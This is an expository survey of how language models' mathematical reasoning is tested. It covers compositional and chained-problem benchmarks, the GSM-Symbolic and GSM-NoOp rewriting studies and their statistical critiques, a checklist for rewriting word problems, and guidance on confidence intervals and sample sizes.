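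Single-step accuracy also helps in choosing which functions to chain. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tests models that predict what a program does when it runs. It kept the 15 of 25 text functions that the models got right at least 90% of the time in single calls, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. Accuracy still fell sharply as the chains grew longer. With numbers, lists and other non-text data, however, the models handled chains of five functions reliably. So the models could compose functions, and the problem was how they handled text, although the text results alone would have suggested a problem with composition.

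### Compositional GSM

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, applied the product benchmark to word problems. They joined pairs of GSM8K questions so that the answer to the first, called X, replaced a number in the second. In their example, there are 27 unicorns, a third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female, so X is 6. In the second question, Peter's locker has a volume of X cubic inches and is a quarter as big as Zack's, which is half as big as Timothy's. Timothy's locker is therefore 48 cubic inches.

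The measure they reported, the *reasoning gap*, is

Δ = S_comp − S₁ × S₂

where S_comp is the solve rate on the pairs, S₁ is the rate on the original questions, and S₂ is the rate on the second questions with the right number already filled in. Each set had 1,200 problems. The researchers chose the numbers so that the new answers were positive whole numbers close to the old ones, which kept number size from becoming a confound. They also had two models attempt each modified question 16 times in all and looked by hand at those where fewer than four attempts matched the expected answer. About a quarter of the questions needed changes to make sense.

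Most models scored below the product. The gap was 2 to 12 times as large in cheaper models as in more expensive models of the same family, even where their GSM8K scores were similar. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved over 80% of the much harder MATH problems but less than 60% of these pairs.

Hosseini and colleagues concluded that memorised test questions were probably not the cause, because most models did about as well on the modified questions as on the originals. Some models solved the first question less often when a second one followed it, typically because the distraction made them overlook a word such as "each". An unrelated first question hardly affected accuracy on the second, but accuracy fell when the second question depended on the first answer, even when the model had got that answer right.

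This is good evidence of trouble with composing, but the second question contains a number when it stands alone and the letter X when it is part of a pair. A model might be worse at reading a question with a letter in it. A fourth version that begins "Let X be 6" would test this, since it keeps the letter but gives the model the value.

### Longer chains and harder problems

*R-HORIZON* (2025) extends the method to chains of up to 16 problems for models that reason at length. A simple addition links one problem to the next. If the first answer is 6 and the second problem needs the number 20, the text defines that number as the first answer plus 14. The model must get every problem in the chain right. The table compares results for five AIME problems with the fifth power of the single-problem score, a rough benchmark because it treats all the problems as equally hard.

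| Model and competition | One problem | Predicted for five | Observed for five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 72% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 67% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 51% | 24.6% |

The first drop, of over 24 points, is almost entirely what independent errors would produce. The other two are far larger than that.

These failures look more like a difficulty with long responses than with composing. In the study's error analysis, models rarely got the linking addition wrong. Most errors occurred within individual problems, and models often stopped before answering them all. The mistakes of a 7-billion-parameter model clustered 4,000 to 6,000 tokens into the response, and those of a 32-billion-parameter model at 8,000 to 10,000. A set of unlinked problems in one prompt would help to separate the two explanations.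 *R-HORIZON* cites Pan and colleagues (2025), who found that models did worse when they had to answer several independent questions at once.

The format of the prompt can matter as much as the link between problems. Liu and colleagues gave four DeepSeek models pairs of unrelated MATH problems. The models solved the second problem 36.2% of the time when the prompt left out the first, and 57.2% of the time when it included the answer to the first, even though that answer was of no mathematical use. The instructions in the two prompts also differed, which may explain the improvement.

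In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of composition, in which the model has to merge two skills rather than use one after the other. Their 40 problem generators cover topics from arithmetic to geometry, and each generator has its own measure of complexity. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on two skills separately and tested it on problems that needed both. Training raised accuracy on the separate skills, often to more than 69%, but usually improved it little on the combined problems. For one pair, greatest common divisors and polynomial roots, accuracy on the combined problems did not improve.

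The product benchmark doesn't apply here, because a model could master both skills and still fail a combined problem that requires an idea neither skill contains. One *OMEGA* example is to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. Both are divisible by x² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that has practised finding real roots might look for a shared one and wrongly conclude that the polynomials have no common factor, since the only real root of the first is 1 and those of the second are 2 and −2.

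Sun and colleagues also gave four leading models of early 2025 100 problems at each complexity level, and accuracy fell from near 100% to near zero as complexity rose. To find out why, they examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to problems about the rank of a matrix, which takes a long series of routine calculations to determine. Calculation fell from about 65% of the reasoning at the lowest level to less than 40% at the highest, while the share of guesses rose. The remaining calculations were more accurate than those at the lowest level. As the matrices grew, the model increasingly guessed instead of calculating, so its failures weren't due only to having more chances to make a mistake.

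Another approach is to split existing problems into steps. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), Wang, Ma and colleagues had a strong model break 354 competition-style problems into intermediate steps. They then tested six models on each step separately and on the whole problem with increasing amounts of help. In 33% to 48% of cases, depending on the model, it solved every tested step but never the whole problem, even when given a plan and all the intermediate answers. Removing apparent grading errors lowered the range to 24% to 37%.

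These percentages describe an unusual set of problems, since Wang and colleagues selected those where one small model had failed on the whole but solved the parts. The standard for solving a step was also low, since one success in eight attempts was enough. A model with a 30% chance of solving a step on each attempt would pass 94% of the time. More importantly, the researchers left out the final step, because its answer is the answer to the whole problem. A model that can't do that step would therefore appear to have trouble composing steps. The study does show convincingly that the right plan helps. On 38 recent AIME problems, it raised the number solved from 2 to 17, while a plan from a different problem raised it to 5.

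Training can reduce a real shortfall on chained problems. In *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on chains of two problems raised a small model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%. *Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar improvement, but only if the model had seen some composed examples in an earlier training stage.

### Depth, width and order in word problems

Chained word problems vary in many ways besides the number of links. Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues (2025), in *MathGAP*, gained more control by generating the solution first, as a tree with the given facts at the ends of the branches and the answer at the root. The sentences of the problem then come from the facts. Four properties of the tree can vary:

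- Depth is the largest number of steps between the answer and a given fact.
- Width is the number of given facts.
- Shape is linear if each step uses at most one earlier result, and nonlinear if some step needs two or more.
- Order is the sequence in which the facts appear in the text.

In one example, Isabella has 17 apples, Lucy has 10 more than Isabella and 11 more than John, and Emily has 9 fewer than John. So Lucy has 27, John has 16 and Emily has 7. The tree for this problem has depth 3 and width 4, and it is linear because each step uses only the result before it.

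Opedal and colleagues generated 400 problems for each setting, with starting quantities from 2 to 20, and tested five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3. Accuracy generally fell with both depth and width. The depth test doesn't fully isolate depth, because each extra step in a linear problem also adds a sentence. The width test kept depth at 1 by using flat problems, which asked for the total of 7 to 11 quantities. The Llama models and Mixtral generally did worse on flat problems than on deep ones with the same number of sentences. The average total in the flat problems rises from about 77 for seven quantities to 121 for eleven, so number size may have contributed to the lower accuracy.

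They also compared shapes at equal width. A nonlinear problem of depth 3 has ten facts, as many as a linear one of depth 9, and the nonlinear problems were considerably harder in most cases. One reason may be that the model has to keep a result for later while it works on something else. Another possible reason is that these problems use an awkward kind of sentence, which says that the difference between two people's apples equals the difference between two other people's. Both kinds of error appeared in the responses. Testing one-step problems that use the awkward sentence would show how much of the difficulty comes from reading it.

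The test of order is the cleanest of the four. Opedal and colleagues moved one sentence of a linear problem to the front and changed nothing else, so the calculation stayed the same. All the models did worse. Surprisingly, accuracy was lowest when the sentence came from the middle of the problem rather than the end.

### Nine factors in algebra

The most extensive attempt to separate such factors is *Beyond Accuracy: Diagnosing Algebraic Reasoning Failures in LLMs Across Nine Complexity Dimensions* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the similarly titled CheckList paper. A program generated expressions meant to vary one factor while keeping the other eight at their minimum. Seven models, from Llama 3 8B to Qwen3 235B, had to solve them step by step and give the answer on the last line.

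| Factor | Range | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Terms in a plain sum | 3 to 376 | All but Qwen3 235B near 0% from 251 terms |
| Nesting depth | 1 to 8 | All at 100% up to depth 4; only Qwen3 235B above 0% at depth 8 |
| Type of operation | 12 types | No model below 75% |
| Separate products to add | 2 to 200 | All at 100% up to 12 products and at 0% from 30 |
| Operations in each of two branches | 0 to 30 | Llama 3 8B at 17% with 3 operations; all near 0% from 12 |
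| Number of solution methods | 8 problem types | No trend |
| Repetitions of one number in a sum | 5 to 300 | Claude 3.5 Haiku always at 100%; Llama 3 8B fails from 25 |
| Steps in a chain | 1 to 12 | GPT-4o Mini falls from 100% at 4 steps to 0% at 5; all at 0% with 12 |
| Digits in a multiplication | 1 to 15 | All at 0% with 15 digits |

The design does not fully separate the factors. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that length is mostly a proxy for depth and chaining. Adding products also lengthens the expression, from 7 numbers and operators for two products to 119 for thirty. Chain values are capped at 500,000, but that limit is high enough that longer chains can still contain much larger numbers.

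Nesting also makes the numbers larger. In one printed example, 3+7\*(6+5\*(2+5\*(3+3\*4))), working outwards from 3\*4 gives 12, 15, 75, 77, 385, 391, 2737 and 2740. This expression never requires more than one result at a time, because each result goes straight into the next operation, although the paper argues that an expression of depth d requires 2ᵈ results at once. The example is a chain of operations written from the inside out, so the tests of nesting and chaining measure much the same thing.

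For the repeated sums, such as 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7, the researchers added a paired control meant to keep the arithmetic and remove the counting, so that failing only the sum would point to a problem with counting. The idea is sensible, but the control used powers of the number of terms. The paper prints no example, and it is hard to see how the arithmetic could match, since five sevens make 35, which is not a power of 5. A closer control would show the same long sum and state how many terms it has.

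Claude 3.5 Haiku avoided the long addition by multiplying the repeated number by the number of terms. It still had to count the terms, but the grader accepted any answer within 0.5% of the right one. With 300 terms, a count that is off by one changes the answer by only 0.33%, so a small counting error could go undetected in the longest sums. The grader also accepted absolute errors of up to 0.05, so it would accept 0 as an answer to t(t(t(2))).

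### Is there a limit at 20 to 30 products?

Patil and colleagues base their strongest conclusion on sums of products such as 6\*7+5\*3+8\*4. Every model solved all the sums with up to 12 products and none of those with 30 or more. Because models of very different sizes failed at the same point, they conclude that the architecture of language models limits how many results they can hold at once, and that neither training nor more parameters can overcome this limit.

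The number of problems behind these curves is uncertain. The paper gives it as 50 per level, so every solve rate should be a multiple of 2%. But it reports rates of 17% and 67%, which fit six problems (1/6 and 4/6), and the chain results include 25%, which fits four. Elsewhere the paper recommends 50 problems per *factor*, which would be about six per level over 8 nesting depths and about four over 12 chain lengths. These counts fit the reported rates so well that the tests probably used 50 problems per factor. The product test has 14 levels, which would leave only three or four problems at each.

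The curves look abrupt because each point is based on four problems, so accuracy can change only in steps of 25 percentage points. The main text and the appendix also disagree in places. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku handles nesting better than DeepSeek V3 in the main text but fails earlier in the appendix. Still, seven models scored zero at all eight levels from 30 to 200 products. That can't be bad luck, but the cause need not be the architecture.

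A model can do the task with a single running total, so it doesn't need to hold 30 results. It can work out the first two products, 42 and 15, add them to get 57, then add 32 to get 89, and so on. It can also write the products down, since the prompt asked for steps.

A limit on output length would also produce a shared threshold. Suppose a model needs about 20 tokens to write out each product and add it to the total. Twelve products would take 240 tokens and thirty would take 600. With a limit of 512 tokens, models of every size could finish the first problem but not the second. Because the answer comes on the last line, the grader would find no answer in the unfinished response and mark it wrong. The paper states no output limit. A limit would also fit Claude's perfect score on repeated sums, because solving them by multiplication needs only a short response.

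Such limits can have a large effect. Wang and colleagues selected their problems using a small model, which failed all eight attempts at each of the 354 with a limit of 4,000 tokens. With 16,000 tokens and eight new attempts at each, it solved 76 of them. Opedal and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens and checked that their longest problem, including its solution, took only about 2,500. In their nonlinear problems, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B stayed accurate to greater depths than the smaller models did.

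An output limit can't explain everything in the nine tests. Qwen3 235B still solved more than 40% of plain sums with 101 terms, which take a lot of space to write out, and GPT-4o Mini failed suddenly on five-step chains, which have short solutions. Accumulating errors, which Patil and colleagues give as the cause of the chain failures, would produce a gradual decline rather than a sudden failure. At the 5% error rate per step that they use as an illustration, a model should still solve 54% of twelve-step chains.

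A fault in the questions or the grader might explain such results. The program computed each answer from an internal notation and then converted the problem to ordinary notation, so a misplaced bracket in the conversion would have changed the question but not the answer key. The score of 0% for all seven models on 15-digit multiplication also looks suspicious, because with a tolerance of 0.5% a model needs only about the first three digits of the product, which are usually the easier ones to get right. The grader may have failed to read answers written with commas or powers of ten.

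A fairly small experiment could settle the matter by giving the same models 50 problems at each of four lengths (12, 20, 25 and 30 products), allowing several thousand tokens per response, and recording whether each response ended by itself or hit the limit. Half the prompts would include an instruction to give a running total, and a second program would recompute each answer from the exact text that the model received. If the failures at 30 products disappeared, the test had caused them. If they remained, the written steps would show whether the models had lost track of earlier results, skipped a product or added incorrectly.

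## Rewriting word problems to test reasoning

A researcher can hold a word problem's difficulty constant and change only details that shouldn't matter. This tests the hypothesis that the model matches problems to patterns it remembers from training rather than working out what the story implies. If the hypothesis is right, the model should do worse when the names or numbers change, or when the problem gains an irrelevant clause, even though the reasoning stays the same.

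### One problem, three rewrites

The original in this table is a shortened problem from GSM8K.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many did she sell in total? | 72 |
| New names | Tomás sold 48 badges in April and half as many in May. How many did he sell in total? | 72 |
| New numbers | Natalia sold 28 clips in April and half as many in May. How many did she sell in total? | 42 |
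| Irrelevant clause | Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May. Five of the May clips were blue. How many did she sell in total? | 72 |

Some wrong answers would suggest what caused the error. A model that answers 72 to the version with 28 clips has probably remembered the original, and one that answers 67 to the last version has subtracted the blue clips. No particular wrong answer to the version with new names would show the cause, but that version gives the cleanest comparison because every calculation stays the same.

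A model can score lower on the rewrites for reasons other than an inability to reason. If the original problems were in its training data, the original score was too high, and a model that solves 80% of the rewrites can still solve 80% of unfamiliar problems. The new numbers may also be harder to calculate with, and an added clause may change how a careful reader interprets the question. Since 2024, researchers have argued mostly about which of these explanations fits the results.

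### The GSM-Symbolic results of 2024

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple ran the best-known test of this kind in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Each template had conditions, such as one number being divisible by another so that the answer is whole. They gave the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions to 25 models, along with eight worked examples that showed written steps.

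Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on average on the new sets than on the originals. The median drop was 5.9 percentage points, but GPT-4o's score barely changed. Scores also varied from set to set. Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

Mirzadeh and colleagues then added a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer, and called the result GSM-NoOp, for "no operation". In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

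| Model | Originals | New names and numbers | With irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

From these results, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the language models of the time were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data. The added clause supports this hypothesis much more strongly than the new names and numbers do. It lowered the score of every model in the table by at least 15 points, while new names and numbers lowered the best models' scores only slightly or not at all.

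### Could the drops be chance?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) replied within weeks that most of the score drops seen with new names and numbers could be due to chance. A score on 100 questions is uncertain by several points in either direction, as the next section explains. Llama 3 8B Instruct solved 74 of the 100 original questions, which gives a plausible range of about 65% to 82%. Its scores on the 50 new sets were all within that range, between about 69% and 81%, so chance could explain the variation.

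When Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately, only three did significantly worse on the new questions, and one did significantly better. They found some evidence of a general decline across a group of seven models chosen to be as unrelated as possible. The drop after adding an irrelevant clause was highly significant for every model.

Two of the four significant results probably come from a mistake in the original table. The table lists seven models in both a base version and a version trained further to follow instructions, and in five of these pairs the two versions have identical scores and standard deviations on the new questions. For example, both versions of Llama 3 8B have 74.6%, although the base version scored 61% on the original questions and the other scored 74%. The base version's apparent improvement of 13.6 points is therefore probably due to the other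 version's score being entered in its row. The same mistake would explain why the base version of Gemma 7B seems to fall from 50% to 25.6%. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, later reran both base models. Llama scored 55% on the original questions and 47.4% on the new ones, while Gemma's score barely changed, from 48.0% to 47.7%.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues defended a test that compares the average of the 50 new scores with the original score, and by which nearly all the drops are significant. They conceded that the drops would not be significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. In their view, a solver should get either every renamed version of a question right or every one wrong, depending on whether it understands the question. Gemma 2 9B did not do this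 even when only the names changed.

That standard is reasonable for an ideal reasoner, but a student who understands the method and is sometimes careless would also fail to meet it. Failure is therefore weak evidence of pattern matching.

Both significance tests have faults. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat the original score as exact, although it comes from a single set of 100 questions, so their test finds significant drops too easily. Ivanova and colleagues had no results for individual questions and had to assume that all questions are equally hard for a given model. This assumption exaggerates how much the scores should vary by chance, so their test can miss real drops. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, it predicts a standard deviation of 4.1 points between sets, but the actual figure was 3.0.

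### Per-question random effects

A model that finds one version of a question easy will usually find the others easy too, so the 50 versions are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. Długosz and colleagues ran Gemma 2 27B on 100 questions, each in its original form and in 50 new versions. For 56 of the questions, the model got all 51 versions right or all 51 wrong. A good analysis has to compare each question with its own rewrites.

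Długosz and colleagues did this with a statistical model that gives each question its own level of difficulty, called a *random effect*. In simplified notation, the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × rewritten + u

where p is the probability of a right answer and "rewritten" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. The term u is the random effect. It is high for questions that the language model finds easy and low for those it finds hard, and all versions of a question share the same u. The word "random" refers to the assumption that these values are spread around zero in a bell curve. The number of interest is b, which measures how much rewriting changes the odds of a right answer once the difficulty of each question is taken into account.

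Rewriting a question roughly halved the odds that Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 would solve it. A question the model would solve 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and halving them gives 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. A 50% chance drops to 33%.

To see how much the result depended on the choice of questions, Długosz and colleagues refitted the formula 2,000 times, each time drawing 100 questions at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. They tested 20 of the 25 models, all open-weight. Eight showed a significant drop, but only Phi-2's, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant after a correction for the number of models tested.

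A drop that isn't statistically significant can still be real. In this rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new questions, and the median drop was 5.8 points, almost the same as in 2024. The models share training methods and were all tested on the same 100 questions, so their results are weaker evidence than 20 independent results would be. But together with Ivanova and colleagues' comparison of seven models, they suggest that new names and numbers did make the questions slightly harder for small models of that period, though they provide less evidence about why.

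### The new questions had larger numbers

One likely reason is harder arithmetic. In one of the original questions, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, so the tube held 14 balls. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the template for this question only allows totals between 100 and 500 and answers between 85 and 200, so it can never reproduce the original. One version has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and a total of 238 toys, so the tube held 90 balls.

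Ivanova and colleagues tested two models on plain additions to estimate how much this matters. They calculated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is most of the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although the estimate comes from a single template. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points.

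Mirzadeh and colleagues answered that they had widened the ranges slightly because too few numbers met the conditions, and that the models could still handle numbers of this size. They checked the equations in Gemma 2 9B's written solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. This small difference grows over several steps. With four calculations per problem, the model would get all of them right 95.7% of the time on GSM8K and 93.4% on the new questions. That is 2.3 points of a 7.9-point drop, so arithmetic probably explains some of this model's decline but not most of it.

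Długosz and colleagues then compared the numbers in all the questions and found a clear shift towards larger ones. At the size where the two collections differ most, the share of numbers up to that size is 12 percentage points lower in the new questions. They also gave each question a score for its numerical load,

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

which adds up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written in digits. The score rises by 1 whenever a number becomes ten times as large. The original toy question has a load of 5.1 and the version with 238 toys has 7.4.

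Adding this load to the formula made the effect of rewriting non-significant in four of the eight models that had shown it, but didn't always make the effect much smaller. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds of a correct answer on a new version rose from 0.33 to 0.59 times those on the original, so the larger numbers explain a good part of the drop. For Gemma 2B, the ratio only rose from 0.42 to 0.49. The load score is crude, since it ignores fractions, carries and the type of operation.

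The eight models also answered with four other prompts, two of which asked for a short Python program. An interpreter ran the program, so the model didn't have to calculate. With either of these two prompts, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect on any of the eight models. Phi-2's drop of 20.3 points shrank to 2.2 with one and became a gain of 3.6 with the other. Its drop therefore came mainly from calculation errors, which a later section separates from faulty reasoning in more detail.

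Five of the eight models showed no significant drop with any of the four other prompts. This is partly expected because Długosz and colleagues chose these models for their large drops with the first prompt, and some of those drops were probably due to chance and would not recur in a second test. Some prompts also caused new failures. Llama 3 8B solved 55% of the original problems with the usual prompt but only 21% with a simple rewording of that prompt, often because it returned an empty response.

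Writing code doesn't help every model. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested a model that already calculated reliably in its written steps and found that writing programs made it less robust to changes in a problem's names and numbers. A likely reason is that the interpreter runs any program it receives, including one based on a misreading of the problem.

### Ambiguous clauses

Larger numbers can't explain GSM-NoOp, where the drops were much bigger. There the main doubt is whether the added clauses were really irrelevant.

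The models' answer is plainly wrong in one printed example but defensible in another. In the first, Liam buys school supplies at current prices, and the question includes the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. He should pay $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. The second example asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but both o1-preview and o1-mini answered $39, the difference for the food left after the donation. The donation appears as a condition in the question itself, so a reader may assume that it is there for a reason.

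A rerun in March 2026 examined how much such clauses matter. GSM-NoOp had never been released, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, ten from each template, and 945 of the clauses were usable. GPT-5.5 then rated each usable clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and rated only 117 (12.4%) as irrelevant. One of these described a bulk discount that applied only to purchases larger than the one in the question. In one of the rejected clauses, three of a player's baskets were later reclassified from three points to two, which changes the score.

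With the unfiltered clauses, accuracy fell about as sharply as in 2024. With the 117 clauses that passed the filter, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most two points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the version tested was current when the original paper appeared, so progress since 2024 can't explain why the drop disappeared.

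However, 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of a few points. The filtering may also be circular, because a language model that is inclined to use a clause may label it ambiguous, and the filter would then remove exactly the clauses that mislead language models. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the filtering instead, it passed 36% of the clauses, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. But the two models agreed only weakly on which clauses to keep. It would be better to have several people solve the questions and keep only those where everyone ignores the clause.

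Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for the errors of the smaller models of 2024. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave some models eight worked examples in which the correct solution ignores an irrelevant clause. If the errors came only from ambiguity about what the questioner wanted, these examples should have reduced them. But Llama 3 8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving*, rebuilt GSM-NoOp with human review and added a control set, which the original study lacked. In the control set, the added clause has the same length and numbers as the NoOp clause but is a neutral description. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote out its steps, neutral clauses with numbers lowered its accuracy a little and NoOp clauses lowered it about twice as much, while clauses without numbers did not lower it. So some of the drop comes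 from having an extra number in the text, whatever the clause says.

Qu and Gomes also examined the model's internal computation. They found that it first strips away the details of the story, then plans the operations, fills in the numbers, and calculates. The misleading clauses disrupted the planning, and strengthening certain components that worked against the wrong plan corrected about half of the failures. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model only matches surface patterns, since it follows an orderly series of steps and fails at one of them. They don't settle whether the problems are ambiguous, though, because a model that reasonably treated a clause as relevant would also plan an operation for it.

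### Automatic changes to the numbers

Writing templates by hand takes time, so Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) automated the number changes in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. A language model, GPT-OSS 120B, turns each problem into a formula. For Natalia's clips, this is *april* + *april*/*divisor*, with values 48 and 2. A program checks that the formula gives the known answer, 72. The language model then proposes new values, here 30 and 5, and lists the phrases that have to change. The program makes the changes and calculates the new answer, 36. In the new problem, Natalia sells "a fifth as many" clips in May.

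Barker and colleagues started from problems that GPT-OSS had solved and discarded any rewrite that failed their checks. For GSM8K, 732 of 1,885 rewrites passed. GPT-OSS solved 87.8% of these, DeepSeek-R1 70B 80.6% and Gemma 4 31B 74.2%. Barker and colleagues subtracted these scores from 100% and reported drops of 12.2, 19.4 and 25.8 points.

The 100% baseline is wrong for two of the three models, because only GPT-OSS had solved all the chosen originals. On the full set of GSM8K originals, DeepSeek-R1 solved only 83.0% and Gemma 4 solved 81.4%. The problem is easier to see with MAWPS, a collection of simpler word problems. DeepSeek-R1 solved 88.4% of the originals and 96.6% of the rewrites, which Barker and colleagues count as a drop of 3.4 points from 100%. The higher score on the rewrites isn't a real improvement either, because they came from an easier selection of problems. A fair comparison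 would use each model's score on the same 732 originals.

Even for GPT-OSS, 100% is too high a baseline. A model that solves a problem only some of the time will sometimes fail the same problem on a second attempt. GPT-OSS solved 94.3% of the GSM8K originals. If it had the same chance of solving every problem, it would also solve 94.3% of those on a second attempt, an apparent drop of 5.7 points without any rewriting. Problems vary in difficulty, so the true drop is probably smaller. Testing the model again on the original problems it had solved would measure it.

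Changing "half" to "a fifth" also changes more than a number, because it alters a relation in the story. In their own list of possible rewrites, Barker and colleagues separate a change from "half" to "a third" from simple number changes for that reason.

Barker and colleagues call their rewrites attacks, but they made only one for each problem and did not search for numbers that cause failure. With such a search, a researcher could truthfully report that nearly every problem has a version the model gets wrong, even if the model solves each version with probability 0.95. If the researcher tries 50 versions of each problem, the chance that the model fails at least one version of a given problem is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

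Anyone who searches for versions of a problem that a model fails should report how many versions they tried. They should test the failing versions again with fresh attempts, and make the same number of attempts at the unchanged original. A search is most useful for forming a hypothesis, for example that a carry into the hundreds causes the failures. They can then test the hypothesis on new matched problems.

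### A checklist for rewriting problems

It is hard to change the numbers in a word problem without changing the arithmetic. In the clips problem, both digits of 48 can be halved exactly, adding its half, 24, requires one carry, and every result has two digits. The only other starting number with all these properties is 28. The number 64, for example, fails because 64 + 32 has no carry. A researcher who wants a close match will therefore get only a few versions from each template and should write more templates.

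In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) corrected the GSM-Symbolic templates and translated them into 14 other languages. Several of their checks are worth copying. They had Claude Opus 4.8 solve 20 versions of each problem and reviewed by hand every template on which it made a mistake. One problem was to find how much more likely one result with a die was than another, when the probabilities were 50% and 25%. The answer could be a ratio or a difference, so they specified percentage points.

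For a rewrite that keeps both the reasoning and the arithmetic load the same:

- Put the original names and numbers into the template and confirm that it reproduces the original question and answer. The permitted ranges must include the original numbers.
- Change the names, the numbers and the clauses in separate sets, so that a drop has only one possible source.
- Match the number of digits in every given number, intermediate result and answer, and match carries and borrows where possible. Leave relations such as "half" alone.
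- Check that the new story is plausible. A tube of 200 bouncy balls may distract a model for reasons that have nothing to do with arithmetic.
- For each irrelevant clause, write a neutral one with the same length and the same numbers, and use it as the control.
- Have at least two people solve every question with an added clause before any model sees it, and drop the question if either of them uses the clause.
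- Read every question that a strong model gets wrong, and correct or remove the faulty ones before the main run.
- Give each target model the originals and the rewrites with the same prompt and settings. If the originals were chosen because a model had solved them, ask them again.
- Compare each question with its own rewrites, and treat all versions of a question as related when testing for significance.

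## How many problems and repeated runs a result needs

Carefully matched problems can still give a misleading result if there are too few of them. When Fu and colleagues tested Llama on modular arithmetic, it solved 9 of 20 problems, or 45%. It might have solved 7 or 12 of another 20 problems on the same topic.

### What 9 out of 20 can show

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary population of questions. The true solve rate is the rate over that whole population, and the observed score estimates it. For a generated test, the population is real, since it consists of all the problems the generator can produce.

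A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The simplest version is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed solve rate and n is the number of problems. For 9 of 20 this gives 23% to 67%, which is reasonable. But for 19 of 20 it gives 85% to 105%, and for 20 of 20 it gives exactly 100%, with no uncertainty at all. The Wilson interval avoids both faults. With z = 1.96, it is

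(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval is 26% to 66% for 9 of 20, 76% to 99% for 19 of 20, and 84% to 100% for 20 of 20.

Miller recommends the simple formula for evaluations with many questions. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the CLT for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Targeted tests are often that small, so the Wilson interval is the safer choice. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that calculates this interval from a table of results.

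Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many problems. For example, a solve rate of 45% has an interval of 36% to 55% with 100 problems and 41% to 49% with 500.

Another way to judge 9 out of 20 is to assume the model has no special weakness and calculate how often it would score this low by chance. The table assumes a true solve rate of 77%, Llama's score on MATH.

| Problems solved out of 20 | Probability for one set | Probability for at least one of ten sets |
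|---|---|---|
| 9 or fewer | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 11 or fewer | 0.025 | 0.22 |
| 12 or fewer | 0.07 | 0.50 |

A score of 9 is therefore hard to attribute to luck, even if it is the lowest of ten. A score of 11 looks convincing if the researcher tested only one set, but with ten sets there is a 22% chance that at least one will score that low.

### Correcting for several tests

The last column matters because researchers usually test more than one suspicion. Fu and colleagues tested ten sets, and the three lowest scores were 9, 11 and 12.

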